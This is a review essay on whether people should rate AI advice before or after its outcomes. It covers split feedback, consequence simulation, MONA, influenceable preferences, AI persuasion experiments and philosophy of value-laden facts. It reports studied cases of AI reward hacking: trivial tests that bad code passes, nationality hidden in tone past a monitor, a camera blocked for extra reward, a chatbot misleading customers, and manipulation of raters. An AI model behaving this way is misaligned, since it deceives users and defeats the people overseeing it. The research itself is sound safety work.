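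The experiment hardly tests human value judgements. The researchers told participants what they needed, and the true utility formula combined that requirement with the price. Nobody had to decide whether a better picture was worth an extra $400, or whether a restaurant's food mattered more than its atmosphere. The customers also rated the service they had received, with the conversation still in mind, rather than the outcome alone. The forecasts were easy too, since the product descriptions determined most of the results. The experiment does establish that feedback given before the results are known can teach a chatbot to mislead customers, and that simulated results can largely prevent this. Whether hindsight ratings invite manipulation of their own is a separate question.

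One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong when raters see only part of the outcome. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a third model, at $584, whose description did not mention adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that the $950 model was the only suitable one. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain. In split feedback, the policy would write several answers to the same question, and an answer that led to the $770 model should score higher, but only if the outcome description includes the price.

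### Long-horizon simulation

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulate much broader consequences, such as effects on employment or public trust. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model writes a first answer to a prompt.
2. An event model predicts what could follow if someone acted on the answer, then what could follow from those events, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood and an impact severity, both low, medium or high, and a timescale of days, months or years.
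3. The system selects the events that rank highest on likelihood and severity, and identifies groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners.
4. The event model describes how each group would be affected and what would worry them.
5. The original model uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer.

Running the simulation for every question is slow, so Sun and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model on rewritten answers to 12,000 prompts. The trained model can answer without a simulation.

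They compared the rewritten answers with those from three other methods on 100 prompts from each of three safety tests. The language model GPT-4o chose the better answer or marked a tie. The table gives the results for a 13-billion-parameter version of the model Vicuna.

| Alternative method | AdvBench: won / lost | SafeRLHF: won / lost | WildGuardMix: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 95% / 1% | 83% / 9% | 61% / 28% |
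| Choosing the best of several answers | 95% / 2% | 77% / 13% | 52% / 31% |
| Debate between several models | 92% / 2% | 76% / 14% | 54% / 25% |

When GPT-4o-mini both answered the prompts and forecast the consequences, the simulation won 99% of comparisons on AdvBench, 61–71% on SafeRLHF and 50–55% on WildGuardMix. The trained model also won more comparisons than it lost, though with more ties. WildGuardMix was harder because it hides harmful requests inside long stories, which caused errors in the event model's forecasts.

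The highest win rates are weak evidence of long-term forecasting ability. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, and the Vicuna model was an "uncensored" version. It could give a much safer answer by refusing, and recognising this doesn't require a simulation of society. Sun and colleagues also had the language model Sonnet-3.5 generate 100 prompts that look innocent but could lead to harm indirectly, and human annotators checked them. Their method was over 20% better at recognising these prompts, which is more relevant evidence.

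None of the tests checked whether the predicted events would happen. In one case study, a prompt described a plan like Volkswagen's scheme to cheat emissions tests, without naming the company. The event model predicted investigations and public outrage, both of which happened. But its training data probably covered the scandal, so the prediction may have drawn on that coverage. The researchers classed 71.6% of the errors in the simulations as failures of cause and effect. The system also produces no numerical probabilities, so developers could not use its forecasts to calculate an expected value.

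The event model rates the severity of each event it predicts, and that rating is partly a value judgement. Sun and colleagues nevertheless present it as an advantage that the model only predicts events and does not need good values. Suppose a city asks about capping rents, and the model predicts that some small landlords will sell their properties and some tenants will stay in their neighbourhood longer. If it rates the effect on landlords "low" and the effect on tenants "high", the landlords may never appear in the feedback.

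A forecaster could instead report how many landlords would sell and how much money they would lose. The outcome value model would then score how much this matters. The system would still have to choose which events to simulate further, but it could base that choice on people's ratings of similar events.

### Agents that learn from predicted changes

Since 2025, researchers have built many forecasters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that describe the predicted result in text, such as the web page that will appear after a click or a user's reply. These models can predict the result of a single step with about 99% accuracy in simple, structured environments. Predictions of a user's reply are harder to score because there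 is rarely only one correct answer.

The training data for these models range from real to entirely artificial. One project in the survey collected more than a million real web-browsing sequences. Another used a language model to simulate the user, the agent and the environment, producing over 90,000 artificial examples. Artificial data are cheaper, but a forecaster trained only on them learns from another model's predictions of what will happen.

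*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to train an agent in text-based games. In one game, the agent might have to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. It learns only at the end whether it succeeded, so it gets no direct information about which step was a mistake.

The method adds three operations to ordinary PPO training. At each step, the policy proposes four actions and takes the first. The world model predicts what the agent would see after each action. A third model, the critic, then estimates the chance of completing the task from each predicted situation, and training shifts the policy towards the action with the best chance. An action's value does not depend on how much it changes what the agent sees. For example, opening a cabinet can reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may produce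 only a short confirmation but complete an essential step.

The policy, the world model and the critic have separate trainable weights on top of one frozen language model. The world model learns only to predict the next observation, so the policy's success does not directly influence the world model's forecasts.

| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) |
|---|---|---|
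| Ordinary PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with more practice | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with predicted changes | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The first and last rows involve roughly the same number of real steps. The middle row shows that more practice can close much of the gap on household tasks, but less of it on science tasks. The new method needs about three times as much computing as ordinary PPO, so it is most useful when real experience is hard to get, as with advice on medicine or careers.

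A forecaster trained only for accuracy still has to keep learning. In a simpler version of the method, Gao and colleagues froze the world model early in training. Success rates were 76.3% on household tasks and 38.7% on science tasks, compared with 88.4% and 47.2% when the world model kept learning. A plausible explanation is that the policy, as it improved, reached situations the world model had never seen. However, the frozen version had only one training run for each game.

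New information was also hard to predict. On household tasks, the world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. An assistant's forecaster will have the same difficulty when a result depends on something the user has not mentioned, such as another medicine they take.

To deal with unreliable comparisons, Gao and colleagues return the game to an earlier step, try a different action, and play both versions to the end. This shows how often the action with the better predicted value led to a better result. Late in training on the science tasks, the preferred action was the better one in 84% of cases where the predicted values were far apart and the results differed. When the values were close, it was better only about half the time. The method weights each comparison by how accurate similar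 ones have been recently, so the policy learns little from small predicted differences, which are often errors.

The game defines success, so these experiments do not involve human values. The critic's estimate is a forecast of whether the agent will finish the task. To train a model to give advice, developers would need people's ratings to determine what counts as success.

Developers would also need a substitute for replaying the game, and the closest is to give similar users different answers at random. But if results take three months to arrive, the policy may have changed so much that the comparisons are between answers it no longer gives. Developers could make the first serious attempt with questions whose results arrive within days, such as how to fix a dripping tap or get a child to sleep.

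## Whether to rate before or after the outcome

Researchers disagree about whether people should rate advice before its outcome occurs (foresight feedback) or after (hindsight feedback). Foresight feedback may or may not involve showing the rater a forecast, and hindsight feedback includes ratings given after a model has simulated the outcome. Liang and colleagues want raters to learn the outcome first, because a persuasive answer can distort what they expect to happen. Christiano and colleagues, in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, want people to judge predicted outcomes before anyone acts, because living through an outcome can change what people want.

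### Rating predicted futures in advance

The scheme for guarding the diamond uses foresight feedback. A dynamics model f predicts the trajectory, or course of events, that would follow action a in the current situation s, and a person alive today scores it:

score in advance = H_now(f(s, a))

In a pure hindsight scheme, the AI acts first and the people who have lived through the results do the scoring:

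score afterwards = H_later(what happened after a)

The dynamics model still learns from real results in the first scheme. Only the value judgement comes early.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger of the second scheme with an advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second ad. Someone watches it, and five years later decides that paperclips are great and spends their time making them. Nothing in the years between looks wrong. With invented ratings, the choice might look like this:

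| Future | Rating by the person today | Rating by the same person in five years |
|---|---|---|
| No ad, ordinary career | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ad, life spent making paperclips | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Training on the later ratings would teach an AI to show the ad. A more accurate forecaster would not help, because 0.95 is a correct prediction of what the person will say.

Anyone could notice in advance that a life devoted to paperclips is strange, but other changes would be harder to spot. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures. The person has no strong preference beforehand about which ad to watch. In nearly all the futures that begin with a different ad, they still think making paperclips is a poor use of a life, and only the version who saw this ad disagrees. Someone who trusts the majority of their possible future selves can avoid the manipulation without understanding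 how the ad works.

They also describe a case where this goes wrong. If any small change to the air people breathe would slowly drive them mad, then most possible atmospheres would lead to madness, and most future selves would be mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions like those that humans are adapted to. They say the whole idea needs much more work.

### How hindsight creeps back

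Raters can unintentionally bring the problem back. Suppose a forecast describes a city in 2060 with unfamiliar technology, customs and beliefs. A rater today may not know whether it is a good place to live, but can see that the residents seem happy. A rater who relies on that is in effect letting the residents do the rating, and they may seem happy only because an AI has manipulated them.

The description can have the same effect. If a forecaster predicts only the review a user will write next year, today's rater can do little except repeat the user's verdict. A forecast of plain facts about how the user eats, sleeps, works and spends time with friends leaves more for the rater to judge.

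But raters can't simply ignore what future people say. Healthy people wrongly expected to be miserable on dialysis, and patients' own reports are the best way to correct that mistake. No AI that gained from the patients' contentment helped them adapt, so their reports are good evidence of what dialysis is like. Reports from people who have spent a year talking to the assistant are weaker evidence that its advice was good.

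Predicted later ratings are safer as a veto, like Hanson's, than as a score. With a veto, manipulating future raters could keep a bad answer from being rejected but could not get it a high score.

### Decoupled feedback and delegation

When someone rates an outcome matters less than whether they are independent of it. Decoupled feedback is a judgement of a possible future by someone who does not live in it and has not been influenced by it. Someone who never saw the paperclip ad could give decoupled feedback on it five years later. Christiano and colleagues want to separate the person who evaluates a world from the people in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easier to please. For example, in a trial of two answers about sleeping pills, users who received one answer could rate what happened to users who received the other.

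Independent raters may understand little about the future they are judging. Christiano and colleagues try to solve this with a chain of delegation to near-future selves. Each self judges only the next day and picks a successor to trust. The AI predicts these choices, and after many steps, a delegate who understands much more than the original person scores the action the AI takes today. Anyone in the chain can also delegate to another person or to a machine.

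The AI mainly has to know that future people will want to be safe and to have the resources to carry out whatever they decide. It can work towards both while they make up their minds, without having to predict the last delegate's views in detail.

Christiano and colleagues say it is "not at all clear" that the process leads somewhere good, but they argue that people already face this risk because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This is only partly reassuring, because people do not normally have a powerful optimiser searching for mistakes in those choices. Decoupling is supposed to remove the incentive to exploit such mistakes, but it creates other difficulties. The evaluator's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world being evaluated. The AI must also answer questions such as what someone would say next week if it took one action now and another later.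 To detect manipulation by others, it would have to work out what they might have done instead. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if an AI honestly reported everything it knew.

### Preferences that an AI can influence

Rating before the outcome has a weakness too, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such changes with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

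In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before he has seen any, Bob values each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three exposures in a row have these values:

| Whose preferences count | First exposure | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
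| Bob's at each moment | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

An AI that maximises Bob's final verdict will show him conspiracy theories even if it can act only once. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores the person's earlier views. They consider ordinary RLHF similar, since raters compare answers after reading them. These raters have not seen the outcome, but the answers may already have influenced them.

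Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts with sensible ones. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he begins to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might similarly reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would later have questioned.

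An AI that follows someone's initial preferences can make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that follows his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One scores actions by the preferences people would have developed without the AI. This gives the AI no reason to help anyone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is much of the point of a tutor or therapist. Another allows a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would prefer it to the AI doing nothing, and in Bob's case this leaves the AI with nothing it can do.

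Making the AI more short-sighted is also only a partial solution. It rules out manipulation that takes many steps, but not clickbait, which works in one. An AI that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait, because clickbait eventually loses users' trust.

We cannot tell from the mathematics which of Bob's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the AI were introducing Bob to classical music that he disliked at first, many people would favour his later preferences. Developers therefore make a value judgement when they decide when to collect ratings, as they do when they choose the raters.

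### MONA: approval in advance instead of long-run reward

An AI agent that takes many steps has further opportunities to corrupt its own evaluation. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes the reward for doing so. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to raise

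reward now + expected total of all later rewards

while MONA trains it to raise

reward now + an overseer's approval of the step

The overseer judges how useful each step will be, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that look promising to the overseer. If an early step secretly sets up a trick, the trick's later success adds nothing to that step's reward.

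Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass | Write better tests, and code that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decide about as well as possible without the nationality |
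| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in a second block for extra reward | Push in one block |

The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid world. In the loan task, the researchers made the "correct" decision match the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent trained in the ordinary way described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality found almost none. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

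In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. The researchers cite this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and argue that foresight will be safer for future superhuman models.

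The result shows that simulated outcomes can reward a hidden trick. It isn't evidence that hindsight changes people's values, because no people took part and the fault lay in a reward that favoured using nationality. MONA also doesn't address single-step tricks. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, which is close to the problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve.

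### The cost of an overseer without foresight

MONA's performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if the overseer has perfect foresight when giving approvals. If the approvals reflect how well an expert could do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid world, the agent had to look further ahead for itself to solve the task when approvals were noisier, but it returned to the camera trick when it looked too far ahead. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate distance gave good results without the trick.

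A MONA agent will rarely learn a good plan that its overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would not have approved it. The researchers therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

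An overseer who underestimated the risk of harm from withdrawal would approve advice to stop taking sleeping pills at once. MONA would then train the policy to give that advice, and the harm to users would not lower the policy's reward. Rating in advance without a forecast therefore brings back the problem that split feedback was meant to solve.

Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to consult a prediction market, but warn that the traders' predictions could lead the overseer to approve a trick without knowing about it. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly expect a high reward. Split feedback reduces this risk by asking the forecaster about outcomes instead of rewards, as long as the description includes the effect of nationality on the decision.

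The two designs still conflict, because split feedback is meant to reward advice that works even when raters can't see why, and MONA deliberately withholds that reward. The case for split feedback is stronger for a single answer about sleeping pills than for an agent that acts on its own for weeks and could interfere with the evidence of its success.

### How far AI can move opinions

Both sides assume that an AI can influence the people who judge it. Experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) support this. The paper analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

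The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

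The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so shorter messages reduce an AI's influence but don't eliminate it.

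In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

These experiments measured opinions about policies, which combine beliefs with values. The AI in the main experiments had instructions to persuade by providing information, so much of the change may have been in what people believed. The results therefore support Liang and colleagues' worry about distorted expectations more directly than their worry about altered values. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, so they are weak evidence of what years of advice could do. But the results are a good reason to keep raters from seeing what the AI being trained writes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned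 AI could use persuasion on the people auditing it.

### Getting both protections

The two recommendations guard against different errors, so they conflict less than they seem to. Liang and colleagues' hindsight value replaces the person's beliefs about the world with a model's predictions, but their definitions keep the person's preferences fixed, so their mathematical argument does not cover an assistant that changes those preferences.

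Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, but the assistant persuades them to buy a cheaper 4K set, and they are delighted with it. The assistant gave good advice if nobody could see the difference from the customer's sofa. But if it made the customer feel foolish for caring about picture quality, it changed what they wanted. The customer could rate the advice equally highly in both cases, even after a year of watching the television. This problem could not affect the measure of true utility in Liang and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers fixed each customer's requirement in advance.

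Simulation can combine the two approaches. A rating of a simulated outcome is hindsight feedback because the rater sees the result, and it is also foresight feedback if nobody has acted yet. In Liang and colleagues' method, the evaluator also knows the earlier conversation, but developers could instead show the simulated outcome to someone who hasn't read that conversation.

| Rater | Protection against false expectations | Protection against changed values |
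|---|---|---|
| User, straight after the conversation | None | None |
| User, after seeing the result | Good, for facts the result reveals | None |
| Outsider who reads only the answer | None | Partial, since the answer can still persuade |
| Outsider who sees an independent forecast of the outcome | As good as the forecast and description | Good, if the rater doesn't defer to the people described |

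Split feedback uses the last arrangement, which offers these protections but can require raters to judge outcomes they struggle to understand. Most people can judge three months of sleep and withdrawal symptoms. Judging a city after 20 years of capped rents is much harder, and judging a society with unfamiliar values may be impossible. Developers could ask raters about shorter periods, as in the chain of delegation, or leave such outcomes out of training.

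Developers should also collect new ratings from time to time, or the outcome value model will keep reflecting the views of its first raters. Finding independent raters will get harder, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Developers can still choose people who have not seen the advice in question, and let them decide in advance which kinds of influence they would welcome, such as being taught a language or encouraged to exercise.

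Users' ratings are still useful for comparison. Suppose outsiders rate a failed café 0.2, while people who opened one on the assistant's advice rate it 0.8. The outsiders may be underestimating how well people adapt, as healthy people did with dialysis patients. Developers could check by asking owners of failed cafés who never consulted the assistant. If they also say 0.8, the outsiders probably need a better description of what failure is like. If they say 0.3, developers should read the assistant's conversations before counting its users' contentment as a success.

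## Values inside forecasts and facts inside values

Split feedback leaves the facts to a forecaster and the values to raters, but many philosophers doubt that facts and values can be separated so neatly. Scientists may need value judgements to reach factual conclusions, and words such as "exploited" both describe and condemn. Psychologists have also found that people's moral views affect what they expect to happen.

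### How bad a mistake would be

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot do their job without making value judgements. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he reasoned, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

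Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Suppose wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs A, wrongly rejecting it costs R, and the hypothesis has probability p. Accepting it then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is better when

p > A / (A + R)

If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the manufacturer should be more than 99.9% sure that a drug is safe before selling it. If selling faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, being more than 80% sure that the buckles are good is enough. Evidence can raise or lower the probability that the drug is safe or the buckles are good, but how bad each mistake would be is a value judgement.

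Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 97% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for both of them will make the wrong decision for one. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away usable vaccine. The scientist should report the 97% and let the vet and the doctor each apply their own values.

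Split feedback follows the same rule, since the forecaster reports probabilities and the outcome value model weighs the results. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't fit ordinary science, since textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to each.

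Rudner's rejoinder has less force against a machine forecaster. Developers score its numbers, and under the Brier score the best number to report is the true probability, however terrible the event would be. Values get into the number only if developers penalise some errors more than others. A cautious developer might multiply the penalty by w whenever harm occurs, so that the forecaster rarely underestimates it. If the true chance of harm is q, the forecaster then does best by reporting

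p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 10, the 5% chance of withdrawal harm after tapering off sleeping pills becomes 34%. If the chances of good sleep and relapse shrink in proportion, the expected value of tapering falls from 0.74 to 0.51. Split feedback would count the badness of harm twice, in the inflated probability and in the low value that raters give it. Caution works better as a separate setting.

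### Choices that come before the probability

Even an honest probability depends on earlier decisions about data and methods. Douglas illustrates this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists have classified the same slides of female rats' livers three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on every slide, so they settled the classification by majority vote. Their results led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

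If a pathologist counts every doubtful growth as cancer, dioxin looks more dangerous and industry may face needless costs, while counting none of them may leave the public exposed to a poison. Researchers normally guard against bias by hiding which animals received which dose, but this could not fully work here because the two higher doses had caused other liver damage that was visible on the slides.

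Toxicologists also had to choose between two models of how dioxin causes cancer. In one, doses below some threshold are harmless. In the other, the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The 50 rats given the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats. But if that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, a group of 50 would contain no extra cases about 60% of the time, so the data fit either model. A larger study would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

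Douglas argues that when the evidence allows more than one choice, scientists should consider what would happen if they chose wrongly. They cannot leave this to policy makers, who never see most of the choices. She does not think that values can serve as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

Developers of a forecaster face similar decisions. Suppose the forecaster learns from the records of 100 people who stopped their sleeping pills abruptly. Thirty suffered clear harm, 20 felt shaky for a few days, and 50 had no trouble. The forecaster will learn to report a 50% chance of "withdrawal harm" if its developers count a few shaky days as harm, and 30% if they don't. Either way its forecasts will match its records, so a calibration test cannot show which definition is better.

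With split feedback, developers can avoid this particular problem by recording shaky days as a separate outcome and asking raters how bad those days are. This moves the value judgement from the person labelling the records to the raters. Someone still has to decide which records to trust and what to assume about kinds of people the records don't cover.

Scientists can also report such choices instead of settling them. They can give a range, repeat a calculation with several models, or state which assumption a result depends on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, advises its authors to say when scientists understand a process poorly and to give full probabilities only where the evidence supports them. Some defenders of value-free science argue that researchers can hedge any claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns,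 and that the remaining risk of error is then too small to matter.

But claims hedged this far are often useless. "Between 1% and 90% of people who stop at once will suffer harm" is almost certainly true, but it would not help anyone decide what to do. Somebody also has to judge when a range is wide enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele likewise concludes that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, even if Rudner's own argument needs repair.

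Moderate hedging is still worthwhile for developers because it shows which choices matter. In the example, stopping at once has an expected value of 0.49 if the chance of harm is 30% and 0.35 if it is 50%. Tapering has an expected value of 0.74, or 0.66 if the looser definition triples its risk to 15%. Tapering is better in every case, so developers can train the policy to recommend it without first agreeing on a definition. If the ranking changed with the definition, developers would know they faced a value judgement and could put it to the raters.

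### Forecasts in words

A forecaster that writes a summary cannot use Jeffrey's reply, because it has to decide what to assert and what to leave out. Suppose someone who stops a pill abruptly faces these two risks, with invented numbers:

| Effect | Chance | Loss of value if it happens | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Seizure | 1% | 0.90 | 0.009 |

A summary of every outcome with at least a 5% chance would mention the headache and omit the seizure, while a summary of every outcome with an expected loss above 0.005 would do the reverse, so neither cut-off is neutral. Sun and colleagues' simulator makes this kind of selection using its own severity scores.

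A single word can hide the same decision. A forecaster who writes "tapering is safe" when there is a 5% risk of harm has judged that risk acceptable, and a reader who would have rejected it can't tell it is there. Where possible, the forecaster should give its full probabilities to the program that calculates expected values, and write summaries only to help people check those probabilities.

### Is "exploited" a fact or a verdict?

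Suppose a landlord learns that a tenant's daughter is having treatment at the hospital next door, and he raises the rent by 40% because he knows the family can't move. Many people would say that "the tenant was exploited" is an accurate report of what happened, and anyone who says it is also condemning the landlord. Saying only that "the rent rose by 40%" avoids the condemnation but leaves out most of what happened.

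The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like this thick. "Cruel", "brave" and "exploited" both describe and evaluate, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" contain hardly any description. If all thick concepts were neutral descriptions with approval or disapproval added, split feedback could handle them easily. The forecaster would predict whether the description applied, and raters would supply the approval or disapproval.

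John McDowell argued that it may be impossible to separate description from value judgement in a word like "cruel". People who understand the word can apply it to new cases, such as a blow, a joke or a silence. These cases may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding why people object to cruelty. If so, an outsider could not use a list of neutral features to predict where the word applies next. Hilary Putnam added that people also use "cruel" in factual explanations. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is making a claim about causes as well as criticising the king.

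Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defend the separation. They think philosophers can analyse thick concepts into thin evaluations and descriptions, as long as the descriptions are allowed to be incomplete. On this kind of analysis, calling a deal exploitative means that it is wrong because of something about how one side uses the other's weak position, without specifying what. This would explain why neutral lists of features always seem to miss cases, even if the evaluation can be separated from the description.

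Pekka Väyrynen defends a different kind of separation. He argues that speakers normally convey an evaluation when they use a thick word, but that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning. Someone who sees nothing wrong with lewd jokes may prefer not to use the word "lewd", but can still tell which jokes other people would call lewd.

All of these views count against letting a forecaster report that a tenant was exploited, so developers don't have to settle the dispute. If McDowell is right, the forecaster cannot apply the word "exploited" without some grasp of the values behind it. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, it would have to know which ways of using a person's weak position are wrong. Väyrynen's view would allow the forecaster to use the word purely as a description, but raters would still take it as a criticism.

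It is better for the forecaster to predict plain facts and for raters to apply the thick concept. The facts might include the new rent, the cost of the nearest alternative, what the landlord knew and what the family gave up to pay. Raters would then say whether this was exploitation and how bad it was. Developers can check the list for omissions by showing some raters a longer account. McDowell's argument is a reason to repeat that check on new kinds of cases, since a list that worked for rents may fail for wages.

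### What a single rating leaves out

Thick concepts are also a problem for the outcome value model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" is a thin concept. A preference shows that someone considers one option better, but not why, so it gives little guidance about what they would want in a new situation.

They also argue that applying a concept such as "helpful" means working out what the other person was trying to achieve and judging whether the action brought it closer, not just spotting features of the action. Such value judgements depend on facts, and sometimes on forecasts. For example, a rater can't tell from the new salary and working hours alone whether a career change was good for someone's health.

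Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate each option under separate concepts, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then choose. The weighing can fail, as in their example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to say that either life is better and still not consider them equally good.

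An outcome value model that gives every outcome one number has to rank the two lives anyway. Developers could let raters say they can't compare two outcomes, and collect separate ratings for security and freedom. They would still need a rule for training the assistant's policy in these cases. For example, they could train it to explain the conflict and leave the choice to the user.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences mix people's values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships may be following an ambition or giving in to their family, and the choice looks the same either way. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this, for example by counting only the preferences that people would have with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences alone cannot determine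 what "full information" includes. Split feedback is a correction of this kind, and the same objection applies to it because someone has to decide which facts raters need.

Edelman and colleagues propose instead a "thick model of value" that would represent people's reasons and how their values support each other. Someone might value health so they can be there for their children, and a model that recorded this could give better advice about a treatment that prolongs life but requires months away from home. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. A modest first step would be to ask raters for a short reason with each score. If two raters both give a failed café 0.3, one because of the debt and the other because of the shame, developers should expect them to disagree about a failure that leaves no debt.

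### When moral views change factual beliefs

Psychologists have found that people often don't separate facts from values in practice. Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people resolve moral conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of the act itself.

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, a later chapter by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes how the studies worked. The researchers surveyed more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation, and teaching teenagers about condoms. They first asked how right or wrong each practice was in itself, whatever its results. They then asked factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, people who thought a practice more wrong in itself also expected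 it to have fewer benefits and greater drawbacks. Few thought a practice was wrong but effective.

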